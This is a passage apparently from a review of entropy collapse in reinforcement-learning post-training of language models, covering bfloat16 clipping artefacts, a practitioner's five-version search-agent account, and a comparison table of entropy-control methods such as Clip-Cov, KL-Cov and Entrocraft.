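Software problems may cause some of the reported collapses. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps. Entropy collapsed at first, but after they fixed numerical problems in the code, the same algorithm made it rise rapidly, as their analysis of DAPO's wider upper clipping limit had predicted.

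Small numerical errors can affect clipping because it depends on precise probability ratios. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. If two programs round the same logit to neighbouring values, their probabilities for a rare token will differ by about 13%. If that error enters the importance ratio, the ratio could be more than halfway from 1 to the usual upper limit of 1.2 before training has changed anything.

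*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* suggests that some earlier reports of collapse could be artefacts of this kind, though one agent benchmark is not enough to establish how common they are. Still, the result makes it harder to compare entropy curves between papers, even when they use the same algorithm. Li and colleagues describe the paper's own method, ADAPO, as aiming for a fixed entropy level, but they left it out of their comparison because it was designed mainly for models that use tools.

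### A practitioner's account

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried several of these remedies in turn while training a search agent. The book, subtitled "What Broke & Why", describes five versions of the agent:

- In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stalled.
- The second and third versions used an entropy bonus. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, a large one produced incoherent text, and no constant value worked throughout training.
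- The fourth version used clip-higher, which only delayed the collapse.
- The fifth version, built on Qwen3-4B, combined clip-higher with Clip-Cov, using Cui and colleagues' settings. Entropy swung up and down, settled near 0.73 and then drifted to about 0.64 by step 750.

Verma credits Clip-Cov with the stability of the fifth version. However, the book also lists a run without Clip-Cov in which entropy did not collapse, although accuracy moved erratically. Verma explains that Clip-Cov restrains rewards on overconfident tokens, but by the arithmetic above, these settings mostly remove penalties on unlikely tokens.

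The accuracy figures are weak evidence. Between steps 500 and 750, the fifth version gained 8.4 points on one question-answering test and 5.6 on another. Each evaluation set had about 36 questions, so these gains amount to about three and two more correct answers. When Verma repeated the step-750 evaluation with 500 questions per test, the scores dropped from 41.7% to 35.0% and from 66.7% to 55.6%. Verma warns against choosing between models on such small tests.

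In a later series of failed runs, the number of search steps per question jumped about 15 training steps before the reward collapsed. Monitoring the agent's behaviour could therefore reveal problems earlier than monitoring the reward.

### What the methods need, and what level of entropy to aim for

The methods differ more in their assumptions than in the resources they require. The last column gives the change in mathematics accuracy relative to GRPO, in percentage points. The figures for Clip_B and Clip_V are from individual tests, and those for the other methods are averages over several tests.

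| Method | Information needed | Main assumption | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy bonus | Full distribution at each position | One strength suits every position and stage | No clear gain |
| KL penalty | Probabilities from the original model | The original model is a good guide | Lower |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Log-probabilities and advantages of sampled tokens | Tokens from different positions are comparable | +1.8 to +6.4 in the original paper, −1.5 to +1.0 in later tests |
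| Clip_B | Sampled token's probability and the position's entropy | Updates at one position don't affect others | +0.8 to +7.4 |
| Clip_V | Full distribution at each position | Updates at one position don't affect others | +0.5 to +9.0 |
| Progressive Advantage Reweighting | Sign of each advantage | Rewards lower entropy and penalties raise it | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Entrocraft | Average entropy and sign of each advantage | Rewards lower entropy and penalties raise it | +1.2 to +6.3 |

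None of these methods determines how much entropy a model should have. Cui and colleagues could raise entropy by removing more tokens with Clip-Cov or strengthening KL-Cov's penalty, but they saw no relationship between the level they chose and the model's performance, and they left open whether an ideal level exists.

The fitted law describes runs in which entropy falls freely, where lower entropy goes with higher accuracy. Under KL-Cov, both entropy and accuracy were higher than under GRPO, so the curve from an uncontrolled run can't guide the choice of a target entropy.

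The side-by-side test shows that the entropy level alone is a poor guide to performance. Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and the adaptive bonus with a threshold of 0.2 all finished with an entropy of about 0.2, but their accuracies were 45.0%, 43.5% and 43.1%, and their pass@64 scores were 75.8%, 74.4% and 72.1%, respectively. Across the training runs in *Revisiting Entropy*, entropy also correlated weakly with accuracy on all five mathematics benchmarks, with correlations ranging from −0.29 to +0.12.

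Average entropy also does not measure whether the variety is useful or when in training it occurs. Li and colleagues' best schedule started with high entropy and let it fall, and Verma found that low entropy accompanied useful learning in some later runs.
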